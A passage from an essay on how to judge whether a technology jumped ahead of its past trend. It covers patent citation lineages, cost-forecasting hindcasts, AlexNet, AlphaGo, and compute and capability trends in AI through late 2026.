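| A to C | 1 | 3 |
| B to D | 1 | 1 |
| B to E | 1 | 1 |
| C to E | 1 | 1 |
| D to F | 1 | 1 |
| E to F | 2 | 2 |
| C to G | – | 1 |
| C to H | – | 1 |

The main path is the route with the highest total. With six patents, it runs A, B, E, F, for a total of 5, and the other two routes total 4. Adding G and H changes the main path to A, C, E, F, with a total of 6. C has replaced B, although nothing about the first six patents has changed.

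*Mapping Technological Trajectories as Patent Citation Networks* (Verspagen, 2005) extended the method and applied it to fuel cells, because Verspagen thought earlier quantitative work had missed the engineering side of technological change. His version produces several main paths, which suits a field where different designs develop side by side. Fuel cells are a good subject for avoiding hindsight, because in 2005 they had not displaced the engines and batteries they competed with. The paths still depend on which patents other inventors later cited.

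*Tracing Technological Development Trajectories* (Park and Magee, 2017) starts from the patents whose ideas survive best in the newest ones. A patent that cites two others is treated as inheriting half its knowledge from each, and these shares are multiplied along each citation path. With the six patents in the example, B scores 0.75 and C scores 0.25. Adding G and H raises C's score to 2.25 and leaves B's at 0.75.

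Park and Magee tried this on 5,203 American solar-cell patents and reduced them to main paths containing 159. Verspagen's method kept 1,821 and still missed 14 of the 58 patents that scored highest, and in desalination it missed 9 of 50. The smaller networks are much easier to read, but the comparison of missed patents is unfair because Park and Magee's method starts from the high scorers and so can't miss them. The solar data also begin in 1976, about twenty years after people started developing practical cells. Park and Magee acknowledge that few recent patents appear, since later inventors haven't had time to build on them.

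It would be fairer to recalculate each year's scores using only the patents that existed by then. Mun, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative identification of technological paradigm changes using knowledge persistence*, did nearly this for 16,468 patents on genome sequencing. One of these patents covers the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a way of copying DNA that became basic to biology. It reached the top of the ranking only in 1997, four years after Kary Mullis won a Nobel Prize for inventing PCR.

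Even this method uses some later information. Mun and colleagues dated patents by application but included only those that were eventually granted. In the 1990s, American applications stayed secret until the patent was granted, so nobody in 1997 could have seen all the citations that the 1997 ranking uses. The researchers also removed patents that ranked high early on and then dropped, because rankings based on a few early patents are unreliable. But nobody in 1980 could have known which high-ranking patents would drop.

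They also tried to predict future leaders from how fast a patent's score rose. With five years of data, the top ten included two of the three patents they thought had dominated the field. The third, on diagnosing sickle-cell anaemia, made the top ten only with fifteen years of data. Frederick Sanger's sequencing method, the most widely used for four decades, hardly features in the lineage because its inventors mostly didn't patent it.

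Some researchers deliberately start from a technology known to have succeeded. *Pre-existing technological core and roots for the CRISPR breakthrough* uses Park and Magee's method to trace the patents behind the gene-editing technique CRISPR. That is a reasonable way to write its history, but it will not show how many similar-looking roots led to no breakthrough. The more recent *Responsive nanomaterials in biomedicine, patent path and prospect analysis* (2025) adds side branches, because a single main path can overlook important information. This would restore B alongside C, but it wouldn't help an analyst decide, before G and H appeared, which of the two mattered more.

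Citations also contain no performance figures, so an analyst who accepts a citation lineage still has to find out how well each invention worked before calculating a jump.

### Forecasting the past in bulk

A hindcast avoids choosing a memorable moment because it can apply the same rule to every technology at every date. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) did this for the costs of 62 technologies, comparing six formulas. The best known are Moore's law, in which cost falls by a steady percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which cost falls by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

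Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially. If cost falls as $x^{-w}$, where $x$ is cumulative production, and $x$ grows as $e^{gt}$, then cost falls as $e^{-wgt}$, which is Moore's law. The square root of the logarithmic forecast error rose by about 0.025 a year. Using data up to 2009, the researchers forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way, and 2 cents in 2030, with an expected error of about a factor of five.

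Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a simpler model, a *random walk with drift*. If $y_t$ is the logarithm of cost in year $t$, then

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

where $\mu$ is the average yearly change and $n_t$ is a random shock. Shocks last, so a technology that has a bad year starts the next one from a worse position. To forecast $\tau$ years ahead, the researchers took the average change over the last $m$ years and extended it from the latest cost. The expected squared error is then roughly proportional to

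$$\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}$$

The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and the second from not knowing the true rate. For a forecast twenty years ahead, the sum is 100 with five years of history and 45 with sixteen.

Farmer and Lafond mostly used five years of history so that they could test many forecasts. They made 6,391, up to twenty years ahead, for 53 technologies. The squared errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Allowing for those runs removed most of the mismatch. Longer histories gave better forecasts, up to the sixteen years they could test properly. This is useful for choosing a trend rule, since an analyst might otherwise expect old data to mislead.

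Solar panels cost 82 cents a watt in 2013. The model's middle forecast for 2030 is about 15 cents, with a 95% range from roughly 2 cents to more than a dollar. It gives a 5% chance that panels will cost more in 2030 than they did in 2013.

Hindsight enters mainly through the choice of technologies. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, including nuclear electricity, which got more expensive. Dropping them suited a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster at the start of nuclear power's record could not have known to leave it out. For decades, American experts underestimated its cost by about a factor of three.

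The 53 remaining series are an odd sample of technology. The researchers label 39 of them as chemicals, a group that also includes metals such as aluminium. American milk has the longest series, and the formula for counting forecasts implies that it supplied 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts, or about a fifth. Farmer and Lafond found that giving each technology equal weight made little difference. That eases the concern about milk, but it doesn't show that chemicals such as formaldehyde are a good guide to aircraft.

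Both teams used whatever data they could find. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures, so they could not include a technology that failed after six years. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* describes a similar search for long series in reputable sources. A technology has to attract buyers, or at least attention, for a long time before anyone can compile such a series.

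Some tests hold back only the last few years of data. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods, describes one in which researchers fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014 and then predicted the next four years. All the actual values fell within the predicted range. But the researchers already knew that Moore's law had worked for decades, which is presumably why they chose it.

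Trying several trend rules may not show how wrong a forecast could be. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares Moore's law with Wright's and finds that when one gives too high a forecast, the other usually does too, by a similar amount. An analyst who calculates a jump with both may get a narrow range around a bad estimate. Measuring the jump from a different predecessor is a more demanding check than switching between these rules.

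### When one technology replaces another

A forecaster trying to anticipate jumps needs to know whether extending a trend works less well when a different technology takes over. Nobody seems to have measured this. Farmer and Lafond's errors include some from abrupt changes of trend, but they did not score those separately. Nagy and colleagues used only series whose unit stayed the same. Their price series probably still include some replacements of one technology by another, since a kilogram of ammonia is the same whichever process made it.

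Koh and Magee fitted smooth curves to complete series that already included the new technologies. Those curves suggest that forecasts extending past the replacement of one technology by another could do fairly well, but Koh and Magee did not forecast from the early part of a series alone. How well such forecasts do varies widely from case to case.

| Trend extended | What replaced the old technology | Actual result compared with forecast |
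|---|---|---|
| Airspeed records up to 1928, for 1945 | Jets | 8% higher |
| Power of explosives up to 1942, for 1945 | Nuclear weapons | about 2,400 times higher |
| Wireless data rates up to 1979, for 2009 | Cellular networks | about 700,000 times higher |

The last figure comes from comparing Amaya and Magee's two fitted lines in 2009. If data rates had varied like the costs in Farmer and Lafond's sample, they should usually have stayed within a factor of three or four of a 5%-a-year trend over those thirty years. But the early wireless trend is based on only a few points and leaves out microwave relays, so some of the large miss comes from the choice of field. All three cases are also well known because of how they turned out, so their average would mean very little.

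In a proper test, researchers would choose a list of jobs without looking at their graphs and make a forecast for each job every year. They would then compare the forecast errors from periods when a new kind of technology took the lead with those from equally long periods when none did. They would have to decide what counts as a new kind from descriptions written at the time, because they might otherwise label a change as a replacement only because the trend had broken.

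Even with a clear result, a forecaster could not tell which kind of period lay ahead. For that, the researchers would also have to count how often a promising rival appeared but the old technology kept its lead.

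## What observers took to be AI's trend before deep learning won

In 2011 neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units, were a promising approach that had already lost out to rivals more than once. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, has since become the dominant approach in AI. But someone asked in 2011 how AI was progressing would have been less likely to mention neural networks than IBM's Watson, which had just beaten two champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, or the chess programs that no human could beat any more.

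*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) collected performance figures for many tasks. It came out a year after deep learning's first famous win, but most of its data were available in 2011. In the table, Elo points measure playing strength based on game results, and a stone is the unit of handicap in Go.

| Task | Record |
|---|---|
| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year from 1985 to 2007 |
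| Go | About one stone a year for three decades |
| Parsing sentences | 90% accuracy in 1992, 93.2% in 2008 |
| Extracting facts from news stories | About 40% accuracy in 1979, mid-60s by the early 2010s |
| Transcribing broadcast news | Equal reductions in error for each multiplication of the training data |

The computer scientist who supplied the figures for fact extraction warned that they were not comparable. Still, most of the table describes fields where further gains were getting harder to make. A 2003 extrapolation implied that perfect transcription would require between 600,000 and 10 million hours of recordings, and the lower figure is nearly 70 years of continuous speech.

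Grace concluded that several kinds of machine learning had made "steeply diminishing" progress in percentage accuracy, though some vision tasks had recently sped up. She also warned that progress can slow on one measure while it accelerates on another. But a later summary of the survey, AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress*, includes a note that machine learning had seen more progress "very recently (as of 2017)".

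The survey sorts results by task, so it has no separate series for neural networks. This comparison by function would show a win by neural networks as soon as one happened, but readers could not use it to predict one.

### A method from outside AI

An observer in 2011 might not have counted neural networks as part of mainstream AI. Frank Rosenblatt, an American psychologist, developed an early one, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that its simplest form could not learn some easy distinctions, and the usual story is that their proof ended research on neural networks.

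The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) that the proofs left room for disagreement. In his account, people took them as a verdict on neural networks in general because symbolic AI, which manipulates symbols according to explicit rules, was establishing itself and gaining control of funding. People rewrote the official history after interest in neural networks revived in the 1980s.

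In *La revanche des neurones* ("The revenge of the neurons", 2018), Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières describe how symbolic researchers mocked and excluded people who worked on neural networks. Neural networks later took over the name "artificial intelligence", helped by far more data and computing power.

A history of AI written in 1985 would probably have led up to expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists. Histories written today tend to be Whig history, even if all their dates are right, because they run from the perceptron to deep learning and treat expert systems as a detour.

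Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for deep learning, have said that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks, the kind used for images, until 2012. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes them and adds that nobody entered a deep learning model in the main image-recognition contest in 2010 or 2011.

Results elsewhere hinted at deep learning's promise. Convolutional networks had read handwritten cheques in the 1990s, and in 2011 a group of them won a contest for recognising German traffic signs, making fewer mistakes than people did. But observers would have had to guess that this success would extend to photographs of objects in general.

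### AlexNet

The ImageNet contest asked programs which of 1,000 kinds of object a photograph showed. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and it made an error if all five were wrong. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) reports that the best error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a convolutional network from the University of Toronto, got 16.4%, and the runner-up got 26.2%.

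AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* uses the two earlier contests as the past trend. On the raw error rate, the jump is

$$D = \frac{25.8 - 16.4}{28.2 - 25.8} - 1 \approx 2.9 \text{ years}$$

AI Impacts also calculates a jump of four years using the logarithm of the error rate and six using its reciprocal. It finds these measures more plausible, since cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% is probably harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%. It concludes that AlexNet was not a jump of more than ten years.

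No program could have passed the threshold on the raw error rate. With the error rate falling 2.4 points a year, errors would have disappeared in less than eleven years, so even a perfect score in 2012 would have been only 9.75 years early. To pass the threshold on the other two scales, AlexNet would have needed an error rate below about 10% on one and 13% on the other. Contest winners reached both levels within two years.

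The past trend is also very weak evidence. AI Impacts calls its shape "entirely ambiguous", and the organisers changed some of the object categories before the 2011 and 2012 contests. Russakovsky and colleagues think the results are still comparable because the contest stayed the same size. But if easier categories explained half of the 2011 improvement, the jump, measured by raw error rate, would be about seven years of progress.

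The other entries from 2012 are a better guide to where the old methods were heading. They relied on hand-designed features, which are properties of an image that researchers told the program to measure, such as the directions of edges. The best of them did slightly worse than the previous year's winner. If we measure the trend from the 2010 winner to the 2012 runner-up, hand-designed methods were improving by only about one point a year, and AlexNet was much further ahead of the trend.

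| AlexNet compared with | Error rate | Logarithm | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners of 2010 and 2011 | 3 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| Best hand-designed entries, 2010 to 2012 | just under 10 years | 13 years | 17 years |
| Later pace of neural networks, 2012 to 2015 | 1 year | none | none |

The middle row uses no information from after the contest, and I think it is the fairest of the three for judging how far neural networks had moved ahead of their rivals. But it is based on very little data. Someone who looked only at 2011 and 2012 would conclude that hand-designed methods had stopped improving, and the formula would give no meaningful answer.

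Nobody in 2012 could have calculated the last row, because neural networks had no earlier results in the contest. Their rate of improvement has to be estimated from later winners, whose error rate fell to 3.57% in 2015. Extending that curve backward gives about 27% for a neural network in 2011, close to the actual winner's score. On that estimate, 2012 would be an ordinary crossover, in which one gradually improving method overtook another.

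However, AlexNet's win partly caused the pace after 2012. The contest had attracted 21 teams in its first three years combined. It attracted 24 in 2013 alone, and the vast majority of entries that year used deep convolutional networks. Neural networks may well have been improving more slowly before the win, when so few people were working on them.

The method was old, but its performance surprised specialists. In a 2013 email that Grace reproduces, LeCun called the method "my good old convolutional net" and wrote that the whole field was stunned. He credited the result to a very efficient program for graphics chips, which let the team train a network in about a week and spend eight months trying out tricks.

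Other writers have described AlexNet's advance as a jump without disputing AI Impacts' figures. In *Performance Trends in AI*, srconstantin (2017) called deep learning "clearly" a discontinuous advance over other algorithms in image and speech recognition. That compares methods with one another, whereas AI Impacts compares a result with the past rate of progress. In natural language processing, srconstantin found that deep learning generally did no better than the existing trend, so its success still looked uneven in early 2017.

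Accounts of the field already give less detail about the old methods. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) has a table of contest winners that lists the 2010 entry as "pre-deep-learning features", a label its builders could not have used at the time. The table also leaves out 2011, so a reader can't tell whether the error rate was already falling before AlexNet.

### Go and chess

AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the leading professional Lee Sedol at Go in March 2016. In their 2021 debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how far this win departed from the trend. Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo contained very little new technology yet "broke trends on Go performance". Its components had gradual precursors, but these did not produce a smooth trend in playing strength.

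Christiano thought that Yudkowsky overestimated the jump, and tried to measure it in his published discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky. He started from the best Go programs of 2012, which played like strong amateurs, and Grace's rate of one stone a year.

| System | Improvement since 2012 | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, late 2015 | 4 to 5 stones | 0 to 1 |
| Its strongest successor, 2017 | 12 to 13 stones | 7 to 10 |
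| The same successor, in Elo | 3,200 points, at 200 a year | 11 |

Christiano then adjusted for faster hardware and for a rating method that exaggerates differences between strong programs. His estimate for the successor went from about six years to between seven and nine, and finally to ten, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5". He also admitted that he had understated how much progress it took to reach Lee Sedol's level.

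Yudkowsky was suspicious of measuring Go progress in stones. He said that Elo was the obvious measure, and that somebody might have searched the past for a "hindsightful metric" that made the result look predictable. Christiano replied that he was using a stone to mean a fixed difference in Elo, and that the graph was older than AlphaGo. He was right about the graph. Grace had published the rate of one stone a year in December 2013, so nobody could have chosen it to make AlphaGo look ordinary.

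The early data behind that rate are poor, though. The programmer David Fotland warned Grace that programs seldom played in human tournaments before they joined an online Go server. In one series of challenge matches against young players, the handicap the best program needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year, but over another three years it did not change. Four stones is about four times the average yearly gain, so progress in Go had never been as smooth as the average suggests.

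A forecaster with Grace's graph would still have done quite well. Christiano put the 2015 version of AlphaGo within a stone or two of the best humans, which implies that the old trend would have reached their level between about 2017 and 2019. AlphaGo beat the best humans one to three years ahead of that trend, perhaps more given his later admission. The bigger surprise was that its successors far surpassed human players within two years.

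So the two men were partly talking about different events. Yudkowsky's distinction between technology and performance holds up well, and Christiano's final figure supports it more than his first did. Evidence from before the event also supports Christiano's explanation that few people had invested in Go. Grace found in 2013 that individuals, pairs and university groups had written most Go programs.

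Chess was a much more crowded field, and its record is smoother. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings, which contain no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, was four years' progress. A new version of Rybka took the lead that year, just as the association moved to faster computers. The faster computers raised the average program's rating by 120 points, or a little over two years' progress at 50 points a year, so they may account for about half the jump.

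The chess list provides little evidence about whether deep learning broke a trend. It covers programs that the association could test on ordinary computers, so it includes neither Deep Blue nor AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess-playing successor to AlphaGo. AI Impacts' data end in 2018, and Christiano thought that neural networks had only just entered the list by 2021. The list shows steady progress in programs that searched through possible moves and judged positions by mostly human-written rules.

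### The eras of computing power

Another way to find AI's trend is to ignore tasks and count the arithmetic operations used to train each system, or its training compute. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) did this for 123 milestone systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* and divided the history into three eras. Training compute doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010, and about every six months after that. A group of much larger systems appeared in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, and their compute doubled about every ten months.

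The break around 2010 is fairly secure, since starting the new era in 2012 instead hardly changes the growth rates. But the old era contains only 19 systems, which people chose as milestones decades later. Expert systems were excluded because they didn't learn from data and so had no training compute. The slow early trend therefore covers only the precursors of modern machine learning, which were just part of what AI researchers were working on.

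The evidence for the third era is weaker. Sevilla and colleagues wrote that they decided intuitively which systems belonged to the large-scale group and justified the choice "post hoc" with a statistical threshold. When they looked only at record-setting systems, growth was equally fast before and after September 2015, the era's apparent start in the full dataset.

The size of the large systems' jump depends on which era's growth rate it is measured against. A system with a hundred times the usual compute was about three years ahead of trend if compute was doubling every 5.7 months, but almost twelve years ahead at the pre-2010 pace.

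Earlier researchers found very different trends in much the same history. Sevilla and colleagues report that Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, using 15 systems, found that compute doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018. Alex Lyzhov then argued that growth had stalled, because the largest system of 2020, the language model GPT-3, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017.

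Epoch AI, a research group that now maintains the dataset, changed the trend lines again in 2024. Its *Training compute of frontier AI models* replaced the hand-picked large-scale group with a simple rule that counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest when it came out. It recommended summarising growth in training compute since 2010 as a single trend of four to five times a year.

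| Analysis | Systems | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez | 15 systems, 2012 to 2018 | 11.5 times |
| Lyzhov | Largest systems, 2018 to 2020 | less than 1.4 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Ordinary systems, 2010 to 2022 | 4.3 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale systems, 2015 to 2022 | 2.3 times |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest at each date, 2010 to 2024 | 5.3 times |
| Epoch AI | The same, since 2018, without two AlphaGo systems | 4.2 times |
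| Epoch AI | The same, since 2018, with them | 3.3 times |

The top-ten rule is an improvement because anyone could have applied it at the time. It is harder to argue that the treatment of AlphaGo is free of hindsight. The 2022 analysis treated the original AlphaGo as the start of a new era. Two years later, Epoch AI left its successors, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, out of its preferred trend as "non-central examples of modern machine learning", since they played games and used most of their compute to generate practice games. Epoch disclosed this choice and published results with and without them. But few people in 2017 would have called AlphaGo Zero peripheral. It came to look that way after language models became the centre of the field.

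Epoch AI also tried something close to a simulated prediction, using only systems released by June 2020. It found that compute grew 3.2 times a year for notable models in general and 6.9 times a year for the largest. Starting from GPT-3, those rates give between 0.4 and 3.3 times the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, released in March 2023. That is a respectable forecast for nearly three years ahead, but the eightfold range is wide and comes entirely from the choice of which systems form the trend.

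The web page for Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) now directs readers to a newer analysis. By 2026, the headline figure in Epoch AI's research summary covered only frontier language models, whose training compute had grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

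## Which trend AI capability belongs to in 2026

Training compute measures what developers put into an AI system. To judge whether a new system is a jump, an analyst needs a trend in capability, and in December 2026 there are several to choose from. These trends show AI speeding up at different times. Combined test scores have risen steadily since a trend break in September 2024. A measure of how well OpenAI's models predict text barely changed for years, then began improving about seven times faster in February 2026.

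The disagreement comes partly from how developers build language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of one, from a vast body of text. Developers then use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards good results, to teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. A *reasoning model* has learned through reinforcement learning to write out long working before it answers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

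In the table, Anthropic is the company that makes the Claude models, and METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do.

| Lineage | Publisher | Starts with | What counts | Break found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | GPT-3.5 (2022), Claude 1 (2023) | One company's models, before reinforcement learning | February 2026, at OpenAI |
| Length of tasks | METR | GPT-2 (2019) | Language-model agents, mostly on software tasks | With reasoning models |
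| Combined test scores | Epoch AI | GPT-4 (2023) | Language models from any company | September 2024 |
| Best performance by any means | Nobody, as one series | Depends on the task | People, specialised programs and language models | None established |

### Task length and test scores

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has an AI agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

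$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a task takes a person, $\beta$ is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the agent typically finishes several times faster.

GPT-2 could manage tasks of about two seconds, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That is twelve doublings in six and a half years, or one every six or seven months. Progress has since been faster. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that METR's tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Going from GPT-5's horizon to 16 hours in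 nine months requires a doubling about every three months.

METR therefore needed harder tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included METR's own combined index, the MCI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months and describes the new tasks, which include much longer ones and some that require judgement. In one of these, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Adding tasks was sensible, but it means a jump in late 2026 could come from the new tasks and not from the models.

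*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that the old tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 minutes to 30. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models passed through the easier range in roughly 2023 and 2024, so the scale itself may account for some of the acceleration around then.

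Errors in the human task times matter less for measuring jumps. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount cancels out of the formula for $D$, which uses only the ratio of horizons. An error that grows with task length would not cancel, and one could arise if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data.

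The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In the data Epoch AI used in September 2026, the highest score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Those data don't include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which the programmer Willison (2026) was comparing as new models in November. A point on the ECI scale doesn't represent a fixed amount of ability, so a trend that is straight in ECI would be curved on some other reasonable scale.

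### Counting people and specialised programs

Someone who only wants the work done has no reason to restrict the trend to language models. Including people makes the task-length trend nearly flat, because skilled people could already do 16-hour software tasks. A model that learns to do them doesn't set a record for task length, though it may set one for speed or cost.

METR's *Notes*, a collection of short research updates, includes several attempts at this broader comparison. An August 2026 note examines public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models have made them more frequent. Another, from April, separates the human and AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The contest is a good example of an envelope because a record counts whether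 a person or an AI found it, but the contest covers only one narrow task.

The envelope also depends on how success is defined. In March 2026, METR found that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of recent AI agents' code changes that had passed a standard benchmark's tests. People would therefore keep the lead for longer if the envelope were based on accepted work rather than passed tests.

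### The fall in pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own record of progress in pretraining. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI's many skills come mostly from one source, learning to predict a very large body of data, and that developers should therefore compare how well their models predict. The measure is *log-perplexity*, or pretraining loss:

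$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The analyst gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss is the average negative logarithm of $p_i$ over the whole text, so a lower loss means better predictions.

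OpenAI tested 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased OpenAI model. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power and data used in training, would suggest a slowdown.

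A model on the faster line in mid-November 2026, nine months after the break, would be well ahead of the old trend:

$$D = \frac{0.156 \times 0.75}{0.022} - 0.75 \approx 4.6 \text{ years}$$

At that pace, OpenAI would be ten years ahead of the old trend by about October 2027. But that date depends heavily on the 0.022 figure, which there are reasons to doubt.

A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may also distort the comparison. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 5% fewer tokens, the loss per token rises by about 5% even if the model is no worse. For a loss of 1, that would hide 0.05 of real improvement, more than two years' worth at the old rate. Adding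 it back would reduce the recent fall from seven times as fast as the old one to about four times. These figures are only illustrative, since the size of any uncorrected effect is unknown. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the whole curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog, doubts Ord's explanation but points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss on the chart despite coming out almost three years apart, and that GPT-4.5 did about as well as GPT-5.5. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, came out in February 2025, and GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026. Measured against OpenAI's best loss to date, the first models after the break were returning to a level the company had reached fourteen months earlier, and later models set new records.

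That fits a less dramatic explanation from the forum user gw (2026), who argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved its problems around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from that time in much the same way. If gw is right, the break is a delayed catch-up, and the flat years before it are a poor guide to how fast pretraining can normally improve. gw offers this as the default explanation rather than a settled fact.

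Catching up at OpenAI would not explain a similar fall in loss at another company. Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, describes the curve as ending with three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026, the last with a much lower loss than its predecessors. The article also quotes an Anthropic co-founder as saying that the company trained most of its 2026 models with less than $10^{26}$ operations each, which is less than people tend to assume. A trend in training compute alone could therefore miss much of the recent progress. Nobody can yet combine the two companies' curves into an envelope for the industry, because losses measured with different text and tokenizers are not comparable.

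The 2026 break is best described as a bend in one company's curve within an existing paradigm. OpenAI's models still learn by predicting the next token, and no published evidence points to a new working principle. Several models in a row also improved quickly, so the break is better described as a change of pace than as a single jump. Under AI Impacts' rule for new trends, at most two of those models could count as jumps. The flat years before the bend provide little evidence about whether it will last.

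### When the measures disagree

Pretraining loss doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. At the pace of non-reasoning models, an improvement that large would take more than three years, and an analyst who tracked only loss would have recorded almost none of it.

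In 2026, by contrast, the ECI record stayed on or slightly below its existing trend while OpenAI's loss fell at its new pace. No model in Epoch AI's data beat Fable 5 between 9 June and 13 August. By 13 August, the trend line was two points above the record, or about seven weeks of progress.

On 5 December, METR suggested that models may differ in how well they use extra output tokens, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). This could explain why OpenAI's loss breaks its trend while the ECI and METR's own index do not. The explanation is plausible because loss measures single predictions, with no room to work through a problem, while a benchmark score also depends on how much a model gains from writing thousands of tokens before it answers. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note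 it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

The choice of measure matters in practice because Pachocki also proposed that companies use loss to agree on limits to how fast they advance. Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One drawback is that companies under such a limit would have reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, which would make loss a worse guide to capability when people were relying on it most.

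### Whether reasoning models began a new paradigm

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) makes the strongest statistical case for a break in 2024. It tested eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the capabilities of later models, then added one more data point and repeated the process. This hindcast is small and is scored mainly on predictions up to six months ahead.

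Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the most accurate forecasts on three of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, a single straight line worked best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers had not focused on that situation in reinforcement learning. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break in the trend would be hard to detect.

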